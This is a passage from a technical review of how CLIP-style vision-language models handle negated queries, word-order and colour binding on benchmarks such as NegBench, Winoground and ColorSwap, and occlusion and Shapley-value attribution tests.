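| Bus | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The usual measure of content matching is the AUC, the probability that a photograph that fits the text scores higher than one that doesn't. There are four ways to pair a dog photograph with a dogless one. For "a dog", the dog photograph scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%. For "no dog", the dogless photograph should score higher, but it scores lower in all four, so the AUC is 0%.

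Rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Here the orderings from the two queries differ only in whether the cat or the dog on the sofa comes second, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

### How CLIP ranks photographs

Alshehri and colleagues obtained their AUC of 88% from queries of the form "a X", using ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP. But the model ranked the photographs almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94.

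That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the photographs with X need to move when the search changes to "no X". If a share f of the photographs contains X, moving them all from the top of the ranking to the bottom and leaving the rest in order gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6f(1 − f). For an object in 1% of photographs, the formula also gives 0.94.

The AUC for "no X" is more informative, and it was only 11.2%. If CLIP ignored "no", it would get about 12%, which is 100% minus its 88% for "a X". CLIP therefore did no better than if the query had left out "no".

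For queries with two nouns, A and B, Alshehri and colleagues divided the photographs into four groups (both objects, only A, only B, and neither) and compared the groups' average scores. For "A and B", the photographs with both objects had the highest average for only 60% of noun pairs. For "neither A nor B", the photographs with neither object never had the highest average, and those with both generally did.

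They also changed one word at a time and compared the rankings. Replacing "and" with "or" gave a rank correlation of 0.94 in the paper's text and 0.93 in a figure caption. Replacing a noun gave 0.47 in the text but 0.64 in the caption. Nouns affect the rankings more than logical words do on either set of numbers, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Rankings for unrelated queries had a correlation of 0.27, so the correlations above 0.9 can't be just because some photographs score high with any text.

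A ranking that puts photographs with both objects first, then those with one, then those with neither, satisfies both an "and" query and an "or" query, so the result for these two words is not in itself a failure. Negation is a stricter test because no ranking can satisfy both "a dog" and "no dog".

### Splitting a query into its nouns and a remainder

To find out why logical words have so little effect, Alshehri and colleagues used their vector access to split each query's embedding t into two perpendicular parts. One part is the closest match to t that they could build by adding multiples of t<sub>A</sub> and t<sub>B</sub>, the embeddings of "a A" and "a B". The remainder, t<sub>⊥</sub>, is whatever is left. Because the score is a dot product, it splits in the same way:

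$$v\cdot t=\alpha\,(v\cdot t_A)+\omega\,(v\cdot t_B)+v\cdot t_\perp$$

The first two terms are the photograph's scores with the single nouns, multiplied by α and ω.

An example with only one noun needs just two coordinates, and the values here are invented. The text "a dog" has the embedding (1, 0), and "no dog" has (0.96, 0.28). A photograph of a dog has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of an empty beach has (0.6, 0.8).

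| Photograph | Noun part | Remainder | Score for "no dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.768 | 0.168 | 0.936 |
| Empty beach | 0.576 | 0.224 | 0.800 |

The remainder correctly favours the beach, by 0.056, but the noun part favours the dog by 0.192. If the tester multiplies the remainder by four, it favours the beach by 0.224 and the beach ranks first.

In CLIP, α and ω are nearly equal for "A and B", "A or B" and "neither A nor B", so the noun part is close to an average of the two single-noun scores. The complete scores also follow this average. For "A and B", they had a correlation of 0.82 with the average and 0.74 with the lower of the two single-noun scores, which a strict "and" should follow. A tester needs only the scores to calculate these correlations.

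Alshehri and colleagues then ranked the photographs by the remainder alone and called the resulting AUC its alignment. Alignment was between 68% and 85% for "and", "or" and "not". For negation, it was 68%, although the complete score was only 12%. Amplifying the remainder raised that 12% to about 66%. The remainder was therefore correct more often than not, but too weak to change the ranking.

For "neither", alignment was 17%, so amplifying the remainder could not help. "Not A and not B" gave almost the same result, so grammar was not the cause. On average, the remainder added 0.063 to the scores of photographs with both objects and only 0.004 to those with neither.

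Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the remainder for "neither" encodes how prominent the named objects are. But this remainder also includes any effect of putting two nouns in one sentence, which is unrelated to "neither". Subtracting the remainder for "A and B" would give a better estimate of what "neither" contributes.

They also conclude that CLIP encodes negation but the similarity score doesn't use it. How well this holds depends on the wording. Alignment was 65% for "not a X", 59% for "without a X", 55% for "lacking a X" and 53% for "no X". The evidence is reasonable for "not", which on average lowered the scores of photographs with the object by 0.017 and raised the scores of those without it by 0.008. For "no", the result is barely better than chance. Studying how CLIP's inner layers process these words requires access to the weights.

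### Further training, and negation outside the model

Several groups have trained CLIP further on captions with negation. Alshehri and colleagues tested five further-trained models with "no X".

| Model | AUC for "no X" |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 11.2% |
| NegCLIP, trained on shuffled captions | 9.3% |
| NegCLIP, trained further on negated captions | 10.9% |
| CLIP, trained further on the same negated captions | 12.7% |
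| CoN-CLIP, trained on negated captions from templates | 17.2% |
| NegationCLIP, trained on negated captions from a language model | 19.0% |
| CLIP, with negation applied outside the model | 88.7% |

All the models scored far below 50%, so for the query "no X" they still usually ranked images with X above images without it. The differences between the models are harder to interpret. A model that ignores "no" scores 100% minus its AUC for "a X", so NegCLIP may have scored lower than CLIP only because it recognises objects better.

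For the last row, a program converted CLIP's score for X into a number p between 0 and 1 and ranked the photographs by 1 − p. This reverses the ranking for X, so the AUC for absence must equal the AUC for presence. The 88.7% therefore measures how well CLIP detects objects and is not evidence that CLIP handles negation.

Alshehri and colleagues extended this into a complete scoring method. A language model identifies the nouns and logical words in a query, CLIP scores each noun, and a formula combines these scores and corrects the original score. On their own benchmark, where the model chooses between two captions, the method raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%.

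Part of that gain comes from the design of the test. When a photograph shows a car but no bicycle, "car or bicycle" is correct and "car and bicycle" is wrong. The formula for "or" never gives a lower value than the formula for "and", so the correction favours the right caption whatever the photograph shows. The questions about a single negated noun are fairer because the negated caption is correct about half the time, and accuracy on them rose from 58.0% to 88.0%.

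### NegBench and scores below chance

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, the best-known benchmark for negation in these models. It contains 79,000 examples of photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, the model chooses among four captions for a picture. Some captions state that an object is present, some that an object is absent, and some that one object is present and another absent. CLIP chose the correct caption for 39% of COCO photographs, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger and newer models did no better.

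On photographs from VOC2007, another annotated collection, CLIP chose the correct caption 82% of the time when that caption stated that objects were present, but 3% of the time when it stated only that one was absent. For a photograph of a dog, for example, "This image does not include a cat" is correct and "This image does not include a dog" is wrong. A model that ignores "not" picks the dog caption because it names something in the picture. The model must recognise the dog to be wrong this consistently, since random guessing would score higher than 3%.

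Alhamoud and colleagues also generated millions of negated captions and trained CLIP further on them. Its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 54.4%, but the same training left the AUC for "no X" at 12.7%. Both results are possible because the questions compare captions, while the AUC compares photographs for a single query. If training shifts the scores of all negated captions equally, the model may choose a different caption, but the order of photographs for each query stays the same. The training data also included four-choice questions, so the model had already been trained on that format.

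### Searches that reward ignoring the denial

NegBench's other task is image search. Alhamoud and colleagues added a denial such as "There is no umbrella in the image" to an ordinary caption and checked whether the caption's own photograph was among the top five results. CLIP succeeded for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. Most of each negated query still describes the right photograph, so a model can succeed by ignoring the denial. CLIP's much better results here than on the multiple-choice questions therefore don't show that it handles negation better in searches.

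Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) report results that support this explanation in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. Because the benchmark accepts only one photograph per query when several may satisfy it, they had a text-generating model judge whether CLIP's top result fitted the scene and, if so, whether the denied object was absent. The scene was right for 47.2% of queries, and both conditions held for 40.3%, so the denied object was absent from 85% of the results with the right scene. For NegCLIP, the figures were 62.0% and 53.1%, which gives 86%, so its higher score came almost entirely from finding the right scene more often.

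*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses a search that a model can't solve by ignoring the "no". For "a car is present but no traffic light", the model ranks up to 50 photographs that show a car without a traffic light and up to 50 that show both. The measure, mean average precision, is higher when the correct photographs are nearer the top. Unmodified models of all sizes scored between 61% and 63%. This may be no better than chance, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of correct photographs, which can exceed half.

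A more useful comparison is with an existing method that removes the direction for "traffic light" from the query's embedding. This raised CLIP's score from 63.2% to 73.2%, so mentioning the traffic light had made the ranking worse. Kim and colleagues' method also lowers the score of photographs that match "traffic light", and reached 82.8%.

Kim and colleagues argue that a single text embedding can at best ignore an unwanted object. This is too strong, for reasons similar to those that undermined the earlier impossibility proofs. Subtracting w times the traffic-light score from the car score is the same as searching with one vector:

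$$v\cdot t_{\text{car}}-w\,(v\cdot t_{\text{light}})=v\cdot(t_{\text{car}}-w\,t_{\text{light}})$$

A single vector can therefore penalise an object. The analysis may still explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such vectors.

### Repairs that use the single-noun scores

The most effective repairs leave CLIP unchanged and process the denial separately. *SpaceVLM* (2025) splits a query into affirmed and denied parts. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, use a small text program to find the denied phrase. If a caption only denies an object, they measure the evidence e that the object is present and reflect it around a reference value c, so the caption's score is 2c − e. If c is 0.25 and e is 0.30, the score is 0.20.

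They report these accuracies on NegBench's COCO questions, in percent, grouped by what the correct caption does.

| Method | Affirms | Affirms and denies | Only denies | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1 | 39.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's captions | 73.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
| *SpaceVLM* | 77.4 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| Pokhrel and colleagues, fixed reference | 76.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
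| Pokhrel and colleagues, reference from the four captions | 76.6 | 75.5 | 84.5 | 78.7 |

The version in the last row uses the objects named in the competing captions, which an ordinary search doesn't provide. Its accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points with six or eight captions, although extra captions also make the question harder.

In NegBench's search task, the method with a fixed reference put the right photograph first for 33.3% of queries, up from 25.0%. Deleting the denied phrase and combining the rankings from two phrasings gave 31.7%. Penalising the unwanted object as well added only 1.5 points, which is further evidence that this task mostly rewards ignoring the denied phrase.

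Researchers continue to report gains from further training. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports large improvements on two kinds of negation task. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports an improvement of nearly 15% on negated and mixed searches, with a small loss on affirmative ones. However, its test set had only 70 images. Measuring the AUC for "no X" would show whether such training makes a model rank images without X above images with X, or mainly improves how it matches the rest of the query.

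CLIP fails with "no" partly because it matches content well. If a score mostly adds up the evidence for each noun, better recognition of dogs puts more dogs at the top of a search for "no dog". The repairs count the same evidence against an image instead of for it, so they keep its errors. A photo of a kitchen may score low for "toaster" because there is no toaster, or because the toaster is small or half hidden behind a kettle.

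## Matching two images with two captions

This test uses two images and two captions, with each caption true of only one image. A tester can check whether a caption scores higher just because of its wording, and whether an image scores high with almost any text.

### The Winoground design

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this kind. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and found a stock photograph for each caption. The captions in a pair use the same words in a different order, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", so a model that ignores word order can't tell them apart.

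Each item produces four similarity scores. In this invented example, caption 0 is true of image 0 and caption 1 is true of image 1.

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image 1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Thrush and colleagues calculate three results, each as the percentage of items that pass.

- *Text* requires each image to score higher with its own caption than with the other one. The example passes, because 0.30 is above 0.28 and 0.36 is above 0.34.
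- *Image* requires each caption to score higher with its own image. Caption 1 does, but caption 0 scores 0.30 with its own image and 0.34 with the other, so the example fails.
- *Group* requires an item to pass both Text and Image, so the example fails this too.

A more lenient criterion can be used if the tester knows that each caption belongs to exactly one image. There are then only two ways to pair them, and the test compares their total similarities. The correct pairing totals 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 and the swapped pairing totals 0.28 + 0.34 = 0.62, so the model passes.

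Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, show how these criteria are related. For four scores, the split behind centring gives an overall average μ, an image offset r, a caption offset c and a pairing term h:

$$\begin{aligned}s_{00}&=\mu+r+c+h, & s_{01}&=\mu+r-c-h,\\ s_{10}&=\mu-r+c-h, & s_{11}&=\mu-r-c+h\end{aligned}$$

The image offset r is positive if image 0 scores higher than image 1 on average, and the caption offset c is positive if caption 0 scores higher than caption 1 on average. An item passes Text if the pairing term h is greater than |c|, Image if h is greater than |r|, and Group if h is greater than both. The correct joint assignment has the higher total score whenever h is above zero. In the example, μ is 0.32, r is −0.03, c is 0 and h is 0.01. The correct joint assignment therefore scores higher, but the item fails Image and Group because |r| is three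 times as large as h.

### What random scores would achieve

Suppose the four scores are independent random numbers with no ties. Image 0 then scores higher with its own caption half the time, and so does image 1. The two comparisons share no scores, so both are correct together 1/4 of the time, which is the chance level for Text. Comparing the two images for each caption gives the same chance level for Image.

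A model passes Group if both correct pairs score higher than both wrong pairs. With random scores, there are six equally likely ways to choose the top two scores out of four, and only one of them passes, so the chance level is 1/6. For the joint assignment, the correct pairs' total and the wrong pairs' total are equally likely to be higher, so the chance level is 1/2.

A model whose similarities carry no information about the pairing could score much lower on Text, Image and Group. If h were 0.001 or −0.001 at random and both offsets were around 0.03, the model would almost never pass any of the three, but the correct joint assignment would still score higher half the time. A Group result below 1/6 is therefore not evidence that a model gets the pairings backwards. The chance rate of 1/2 for joint assignment is a safer reference point because it assumes only that h is positive as often as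 negative.

### Early results, and items that test something else

CLIP passed the Text test on 30.75% of Winoground items, the Image test on 10.50% and the Group test on 8.00%. None of the other models that Thrush and colleagues tested scored above 38.00% on Text, 20.50% on Image or 14.50% on Group. People scored 89.50%, 88.50% and 85.50% on the same three tests.

The human results come from crowd workers who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. The score for each pair was the share of workers who answered yes. Seeing only one pair at a time made some items harder. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its images, because a child was holding a magnifying glass in each. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

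In *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), Diwan, Berry and colleagues labelled every item with the other difficulties it poses. They found 38 items that depend on something small, blurred or otherwise hard to see, 56 with unusual images and 50 with unusual captions. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), which draws on the same analysis, reports that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning. One requires reading French words in a picture and knowing which means hot and which means cold. In other items, at least one caption is true of both images or not quite true of either, so even a perfect judge could fail when shown one image and one caption at a time.

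Some items are easier than intended because they don't test binding. "Fishing for compliments" reuses the words of a caption about fishing, but it is an idiom, and the two captions are about different things. Items like this were the only kind on which CLIP beat chance on all three measures.

Only 171 of the 400 items received none of these labels, and CLIP did poorly on those too, so unsuitable items explain part of the low result but not all. But CLIP usually recognised what the captions were about. When Diwan and colleagues used it to search all 800 photographs with each caption, the right photograph was among the top ten for 81.3% of captions but came first for only 32.9%.

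### Swapping colours

*ColorSwap* (Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues, 2024) uses the same format for a simpler task, closer to the example of the red cube and the blue sphere. Each item has two captions that differ only in which object has which colour, such as a yellow umbrella and a white dress in one and a white umbrella and a yellow dress in the other. The pictures came from image generators, which often mix up the colours themselves, so people chose the picture that fitted each caption and discarded items for which none did. The set has 1,000 items, of which 300 are for testing.

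| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP | 61.7% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| BLIP, separate encoders | 75.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| BLIP, image and text processed together | 94.7% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4V, written answers | 91.3% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

GPT-4V's chance level for Group is 1/16 rather than 1/6, because it makes four separate choices instead of supplying four scores.

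The pictures are artificial, so CLIP might have failed because it couldn't interpret them. To check, Burapacheep and colleagues replaced the colour-swapped partner in each item with a random image and caption from the set. CLIP's Group result rose from 11.7% to 99.7%. CLIP can recognise the objects and colours well enough to tell unrelated scenes apart (content matching), but its raw scores usually fail when only the pairing of colours and objects differs.

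Further training can reduce this failure in dual encoders. After training on the 700 remaining items, CLIP passed Group on 63.0% of the test items. The test pictures came from the same generators as the training pictures, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that no dual encoder can bind colours to objects. The training didn't help on Winoground, where CLIP's Group score fell from 9.00% to 6.25%.

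### GroupMatch and Test-Time Matching

In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that Group underestimates what models can do. They propose GroupMatch, which counts an item as correct whenever the correct joint assignment has the highest total similarity. GroupMatch extends to k images and k captions, which have k! possible assignments. Its chance level is therefore 1/k!, while Group's is (k−1)!/(2k−1)!. For three images and three captions, these are 1/6 and 1/60.

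The last column of the table shows the result of a training method explained below.

| Benchmark | Model | Group | GroupMatch | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 65.4% |
| Winoground | SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Winoground | GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | not tested |
| ColorSwap | CLIP-B16 | 12.0% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| ColorSwap | SigLIP-B16 | 30.3% | 88.0% | 94.3% |
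| ColorSwap | GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 97.4% | not tested |
| Either | Random scores | 16.7% | 50.0% | |

Random scores pass GroupMatch more often than they pass Group. This is part of the argument for GroupMatch, but it only makes GroupMatch an easier test. Another part is the fact that a model can be trained on the assignment it favours until it passes Group as well. The same training would work just as well for a wrong assignment, so it adds no evidence that the model understood the item.

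The better evidence for hidden ability is how far the GroupMatch results exceed 50%, the score expected from guessing. For SigLIP-B16 on ColorSwap, the pairing term has the right sign in 88% of items, far more than chance would explain. The 67% on Winoground is much less impressive than the rise from 10.3% suggests, because a model could reach it by matching 34% of items reliably and guessing the rest.

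Whether Group undercounts depends on what the tester wants to know. GroupMatch better measures whether the scores contain any information about the pairing. But a photo search ranks images by their raw scores with a single caption, and in the invented example it would return the wrong picture for caption 0. GroupMatch also accepts items in which an image scores higher with the wrong caption. If image 0 scores 0.4 with caption 0 and 0.2 with caption 1, and image 1 scores 0.3 and 0.2, both images score higher with caption 0, but the correct pairing still has the higher total, 0.6 to 0.5.

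Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1's 91.4% on Winoground exceeds human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% is a Group score. Every item that passes Group also passes GroupMatch, so the human GroupMatch score must be at least 85.5% and is probably higher.

Test-Time Matching also changes the model. It finds the favoured assignment for each test item and keeps only those that win by a wide margin. It trains the model on these as if they were correct, lowers the required margin, and repeats, usually ten times. This requires access to the model's weights, and the result describes the retrained model rather than the original.

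The largest gain came on photographs from WhatsUp in which one object is to the left or right of another. CLIP's Group result was 0% and its GroupMatch result was 40.8%, below chance, but after Test-Time Matching it reached 95.9%. All these items depend on the same two words, "left" and "right", so a rule learned from the few items the model matched confidently could apply to the rest. If it had matched most of those first items wrongly, the same process could presumably have taught it to reverse left and right.

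The program receives the images and captions already grouped and uses the fact that they match one to one within each group, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as free of external supervision. They also set the starting margin outside its usual range for some models because this gave better results. If they judged those results on the test items, the correct answers influenced the training indirectly.

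### Removing what the two captions share

Anudeep and Poddar ask how much of the gap between Text and Group comes from the image offset. Their method, mean-erasure, removes from each image embedding the part that points along the average of the two captions. Let t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>1</sub> be the caption embeddings, both of length one, with average m = (t<sub>0</sub> + t<sub>1</sub>)/2 and half-difference d = (t<sub>0</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)/2. An image embedding v becomes

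$$u=v-\frac{v\cdot m}{\|m\|^2}\,m$$

The proof that this leaves caption choices unchanged and makes Group equal to Text takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}m\cdot d&=\tfrac14\left(\|t_0\|^2-\|t_1\|^2\right)=0,\ \text{so}\ u\cdot d=v\cdot d\\ u\cdot t_0-u\cdot t_1&=2\,u\cdot d=2\,v\cdot d=v\cdot t_0-v\cdot t_1\\ u\cdot m&=0,\ \text{so}\ u\cdot t_0=u\cdot d\ \text{and}\ u\cdot t_1=-u\cdot d\end{aligned}$$

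The second line means that each image still scores higher with the same caption as before, so Text can't change. The third line means that an image's two new scores are equal and opposite. If an item passes Text, both correct pairs now have positive scores and both wrong pairs have negative ones, so the item also passes Group. Anudeep and Poddar then scale u back to length one, which doesn't change any of these signs.

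In the invented example, image 0 averages 0.29 over the two captions and image 1 averages 0.35. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.01 for each correct pair and −0.01 for each wrong pair, so the item passes. A tester who has the scores but not the embeddings can do this subtraction and get the same Group result.

On Winoground, mean-erasure raised the Group score of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 9% to 31%. Across five versions of CLIP and SigLIP, the gain was between 21 and 27 percentage points.

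| Model | Image | Group | Group after erasure (= Text) | Joint assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 11.3% | 9.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 35.0% | 66.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 10.5% | 7.3% | 28.3% | 65.5% |
| SigLIP-base | 13.0% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 67.3% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 16.5% | 12.3% | 37.3% | 70.0% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Erasure also raises the chance level for Group, from 16.7% to 25%, because Group becomes the same test as Text. CLIP ViT-B/32 is therefore 6 points above chance, rather than the 14 it would be against the old level. Its joint assignment score of 64.5%, where chance is 50%, is stronger evidence. With 400 items, random guessing would score that high about once in 300 million attempts.

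Even the 6 points come largely from 26 unusual items. Thrush and colleagues marked these as items in which the swap changes both objects and relations, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", and describe them as among the shortest and least compositional. After erasure, CLIP passed 80.8% of them, compared with 35.5% of the items that swap objects and 22.7% of those that swap relations. Without the 26 items, it would have passed about 27.5%, hardly above chance.

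Anudeep and Poddar attribute about 60% of CLIP's Image failures to the image offset, because in 213 of 355 failures the pairing term was positive but no larger than the offset. Some of those cases would occur by chance. If the pairing term had been positive in only half of all items and the Image result had stayed at 11.25%, the share would still have been 44%. The offset does hide correct pairings, but the 60% figure overstates its effect.

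ColorSwap gives clearer results. Mean-erasure raised the Group score from 12.0% to 35.7% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 37.0% to 67.3% for SigLIP-SO400M. SigLIP's 67.3% is far above 25%, so its image embeddings usually favour the caption that assigns the colours to the right objects.

### Where the image offset comes from

Anudeep and Poddar's controls suggest that the main cause is not some images lying closer to all texts, although the modality gap might lead one to expect this. Correcting each image's scores using its similarity to a fixed bank of 4,126 captions, which should remove a general closeness to text, raised the group score only from 9.0% to 9.75%. Erasing the average of an unrelated pair of captions lowered it to 7.0%.

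The offset therefore seems to depend on what the two captions have in common. In the mug and grass example, one photograph might show both things more clearly and so score higher with either caption. But erasing the embedding of a phrase that only lists the nouns, such as "a photo of a mug and grass", didn't help either, and Group fell to 7.25%. The correction seems to need an accurate average of the two actual captions, which isn't available in an ordinary photo search.

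Anudeep and Poddar tried to estimate the average from captions that scored high with each image. With two such captions, the Group score rose to 14.5%, but with sixteen it fell to 8.75%. These estimated averages also changed some caption choices, which the exact average never does.

### Whether knowing the set makes the task easier

Mean-erasure and GroupMatch both use the fact that the images and captions form a matched set. The same four scores from CLIP ViT-B/32 give very different Group results depending on how much of this information the tester uses.

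| What the tester subtracts | What passing requires | Random scores | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | h above both offsets | 16.7% | 9.0% |
| Each caption's average over the two images | h above the image offset | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| Each image's average over the two captions | h above the caption offset | 25.0% | 31.0% |
| Both averages | h above zero | 50.0% | 64.5% |

Knowing the set makes the task easier, since the chance level triples from the first row to the last. CLIP's result more than triples, going from below chance to above it, so the easier criterion doesn't account for the whole change. CLIP's scores contain some information about which caption belongs with which image, but the offsets usually outweigh it.

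The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Anudeep and Poddar note that LLaVA-1.5, which writes answers using features from CLIP ViT-L/14, passes Group on 30.0% of Winoground items, close to the 28.3% that CLIP ViT-L/14 reaches after erasure. But chance is 16.7% for LLaVA's raw scores and 25% for CLIP's corrected ones. LLaVA also passes Text on 46.8% of items, which CLIP could never reach through erasure.

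Zhu and colleagues tested matching without the sets by mixing all of a benchmark's images and captions together and using a program to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. With SigLIP-B16, the program gave 44.4% of Winoground images the right caption. A program that always found the right pair of captions and then tossed a coin between them would get 50%, so this result alone is no evidence of binding. On ColorSwap the program got 88.0% right, the same as with the sets. It could only do this by usually choosing correctly between the two colour-swapped captions. The assignment still relies on each caption having exactly one image, which isn't true of most photo collections.

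### Passing without binding

A model could still pass this test without binding. Dual encoders tend to favour early words and, possibly, large objects, and these tendencies could together produce a correct pairing.

Suppose one picture shows a large red cube and a small blue sphere, and the other shows a large blue cube and a small red sphere. The image network records only the amount of each colour, 2 for the large object's colour and 1 for the small object's. The text network gives the first colour in a caption a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1.

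| | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a blue cube and a red sphere" |
|---|---|---|
| Large red cube, small blue sphere | 2×2 + 1×1 = 5 | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 |
| Large blue cube, small red sphere | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 1×1 + 2×2 = 5 |

These unscaled scores pass the Text, Image and Group tests, although neither network records which object has which colour. All the vectors have the same length, so cosine scores would pass too.

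A tester can check for this by reversing the order of the phrases. "A blue sphere and a red cube" is still true of the first picture, but its score falls to 4, while the false caption "a red sphere and a blue cube" gets 5. A model that binds colours to objects should pass with the phrases in either order. The tester can also vary which object is larger, so that the first colour in the caption doesn't always fill more of the picture.

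## Hiding words and image regions

Comparing matched pairs can show that a model gives the right caption a higher score, but not which part of the image that score depends on. To find out, a tester can hide part of the image, part of the caption or both, and score the pair again. These tests most directly test regional reliance, the claim that the score for a word depends on the part of the image that the word names.

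### One word and one region

Suppose the picture of the red cube and the blue sphere scores 0.31 with "a red cube and a blue sphere". If the tester covers the cube with a grey rectangle, the score falls to 0.25. The missing cube may have caused the drop, but a grey rectangle might also lower the picture's score with any caption. If the tester instead deletes the word "cube" from the caption, the score falls to 0.24. This drop is ambiguous too, because the caption is now shorter, and "a red and a blue sphere" describes two spheres.

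Doing both at once gives a fourth score, 0.22.

| | Full caption | "cube" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Cube covered | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The word "cube" adds 0.07 to the score when the cube is visible and 0.03 when it is covered. The difference is the interaction, 0.31 − 0.24 − 0.25 + 0.22 = 0.04. More than half of the 0.07 therefore depends on the cube being visible. The other 0.03 must come from something else, such as the caption's length or the rest of the picture.

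Let v and v<sub>c</sub> be the embeddings of the whole and the covered picture, and t and t<sub>d</sub> those of the full caption and the one with the deletion. For a dual encoder, the interaction is

$$v\cdot t-v\cdot t_d-v_c\cdot t+v_c\cdot t_d=(v-v_c)\cdot(t-t_d)$$

If the rectangle lowers the score by the same amount with both captions, that amount cancels out of the interaction. So does anything the word adds equally to both images. The two separate drops include these effects. The interaction is four times the pairing term h from the tests with two images and two captions, but here the tester makes the second image by hiding a region and the second caption by hiding a word.

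A positive interaction could still arise because the rectangle damages the picture so badly that every word matters less. To check, the tester can cover an equal area of floor. If the two scores with the floor covered are 0.30 and 0.23, the interaction is 0.31 − 0.24 − 0.30 + 0.23 = 0, so the deleted word's effect depends on the cube's region but not on the floor. The tester can also delete "sphere" while covering the cube. If the score relies on the right regions, each word should have a larger interaction with its own object than with the other one. A rectangle is better than a patch cut to the cube's outline, which would leave a cube-shaped silhouette.

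### Paint, crops and circles

Anyone who can get similarity scores from a model can edit the caption and the picture before submitting them. Hiding parts of the caption or picture inside the model requires running the model oneself, and some networks allow more precise changes than others. CLIP's usual image network splits a picture into square patches, 49 in ViT-B/32 and 196 in ViT-B/16. Its text network splits a caption into words and word fragments.

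| Change | Access needed | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | Scores | Later words move forward, and the meaning may change |
| Blur or paint over a region | Scores | The picture may look unlike any photograph |
| Repaint a region as background | Scores | The editing program may alter more than the region |
| Crop to a region | Scores | The object fills more of the frame and loses its surroundings |
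| Draw a circle around a region | Scores | The circle is new content |
| Make the text network ignore a word fragment | Running the model | The caption has a gap unlike those in training |
| Leave a patch out of the image network's input | Running the model | The network receives fewer patches than in training |

Researchers also use the last kind of change on models that write text.

Covering a region tests whether the score depends on it, while cropping to the region tests whether it is enough alone to produce a high score. Suppose a tight crop around a surfboard scores high with "surfboard". The board can then produce a high score without the sea, but the score for the full photograph might still depend mostly on the sea. The crop also enlarges the board and moves it to the centre, and either change may raise the score.

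Some programs locate what a phrase describes by cropping several candidate regions and choosing the one with the highest score. The wording can affect the choice, since "the cube" and "a red block" may lead to different crops for the same object. A tester should therefore try several phrasings and report how often they lead to the same crop.

In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023), Aleksandar Shtedritski, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi drew a red circle around part of a picture, leaving the surroundings visible, and found that CLIP's score then depended more on what was inside the circle. A program can use this to choose the object that best fits a phrase, by circling each candidate in turn and comparing the scores. This probably works because people had circled things in some of CLIP's training pictures, so a model trained without such pictures might fail the test even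 if it relied on the right regions.

A marker drawn on an image can also match a word in the caption. In *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing*, Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues (2026) studied a dual encoder for medical images. In a scan with a red arrow pointing to a problem in the spine, the word "arrow" interacted strongly with the drawn arrow. A tester can separate the effect of a circle from that of its position by drawing the same circle around an empty part of the picture.

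### Sharing the score among all the parts

Hiding one part at a time can miss parts that duplicate each other. If a picture has two cubes and either is enough for a high score, covering one changes little, so each seems unimportant. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging over different combinations of visible parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Here the members are the n words and patches, and ν(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible. The value of part i is

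$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big[\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all parts. The weights make every number of visible parts count equally. The Banzhaf value uses the same differences but gives every combination equal weight.

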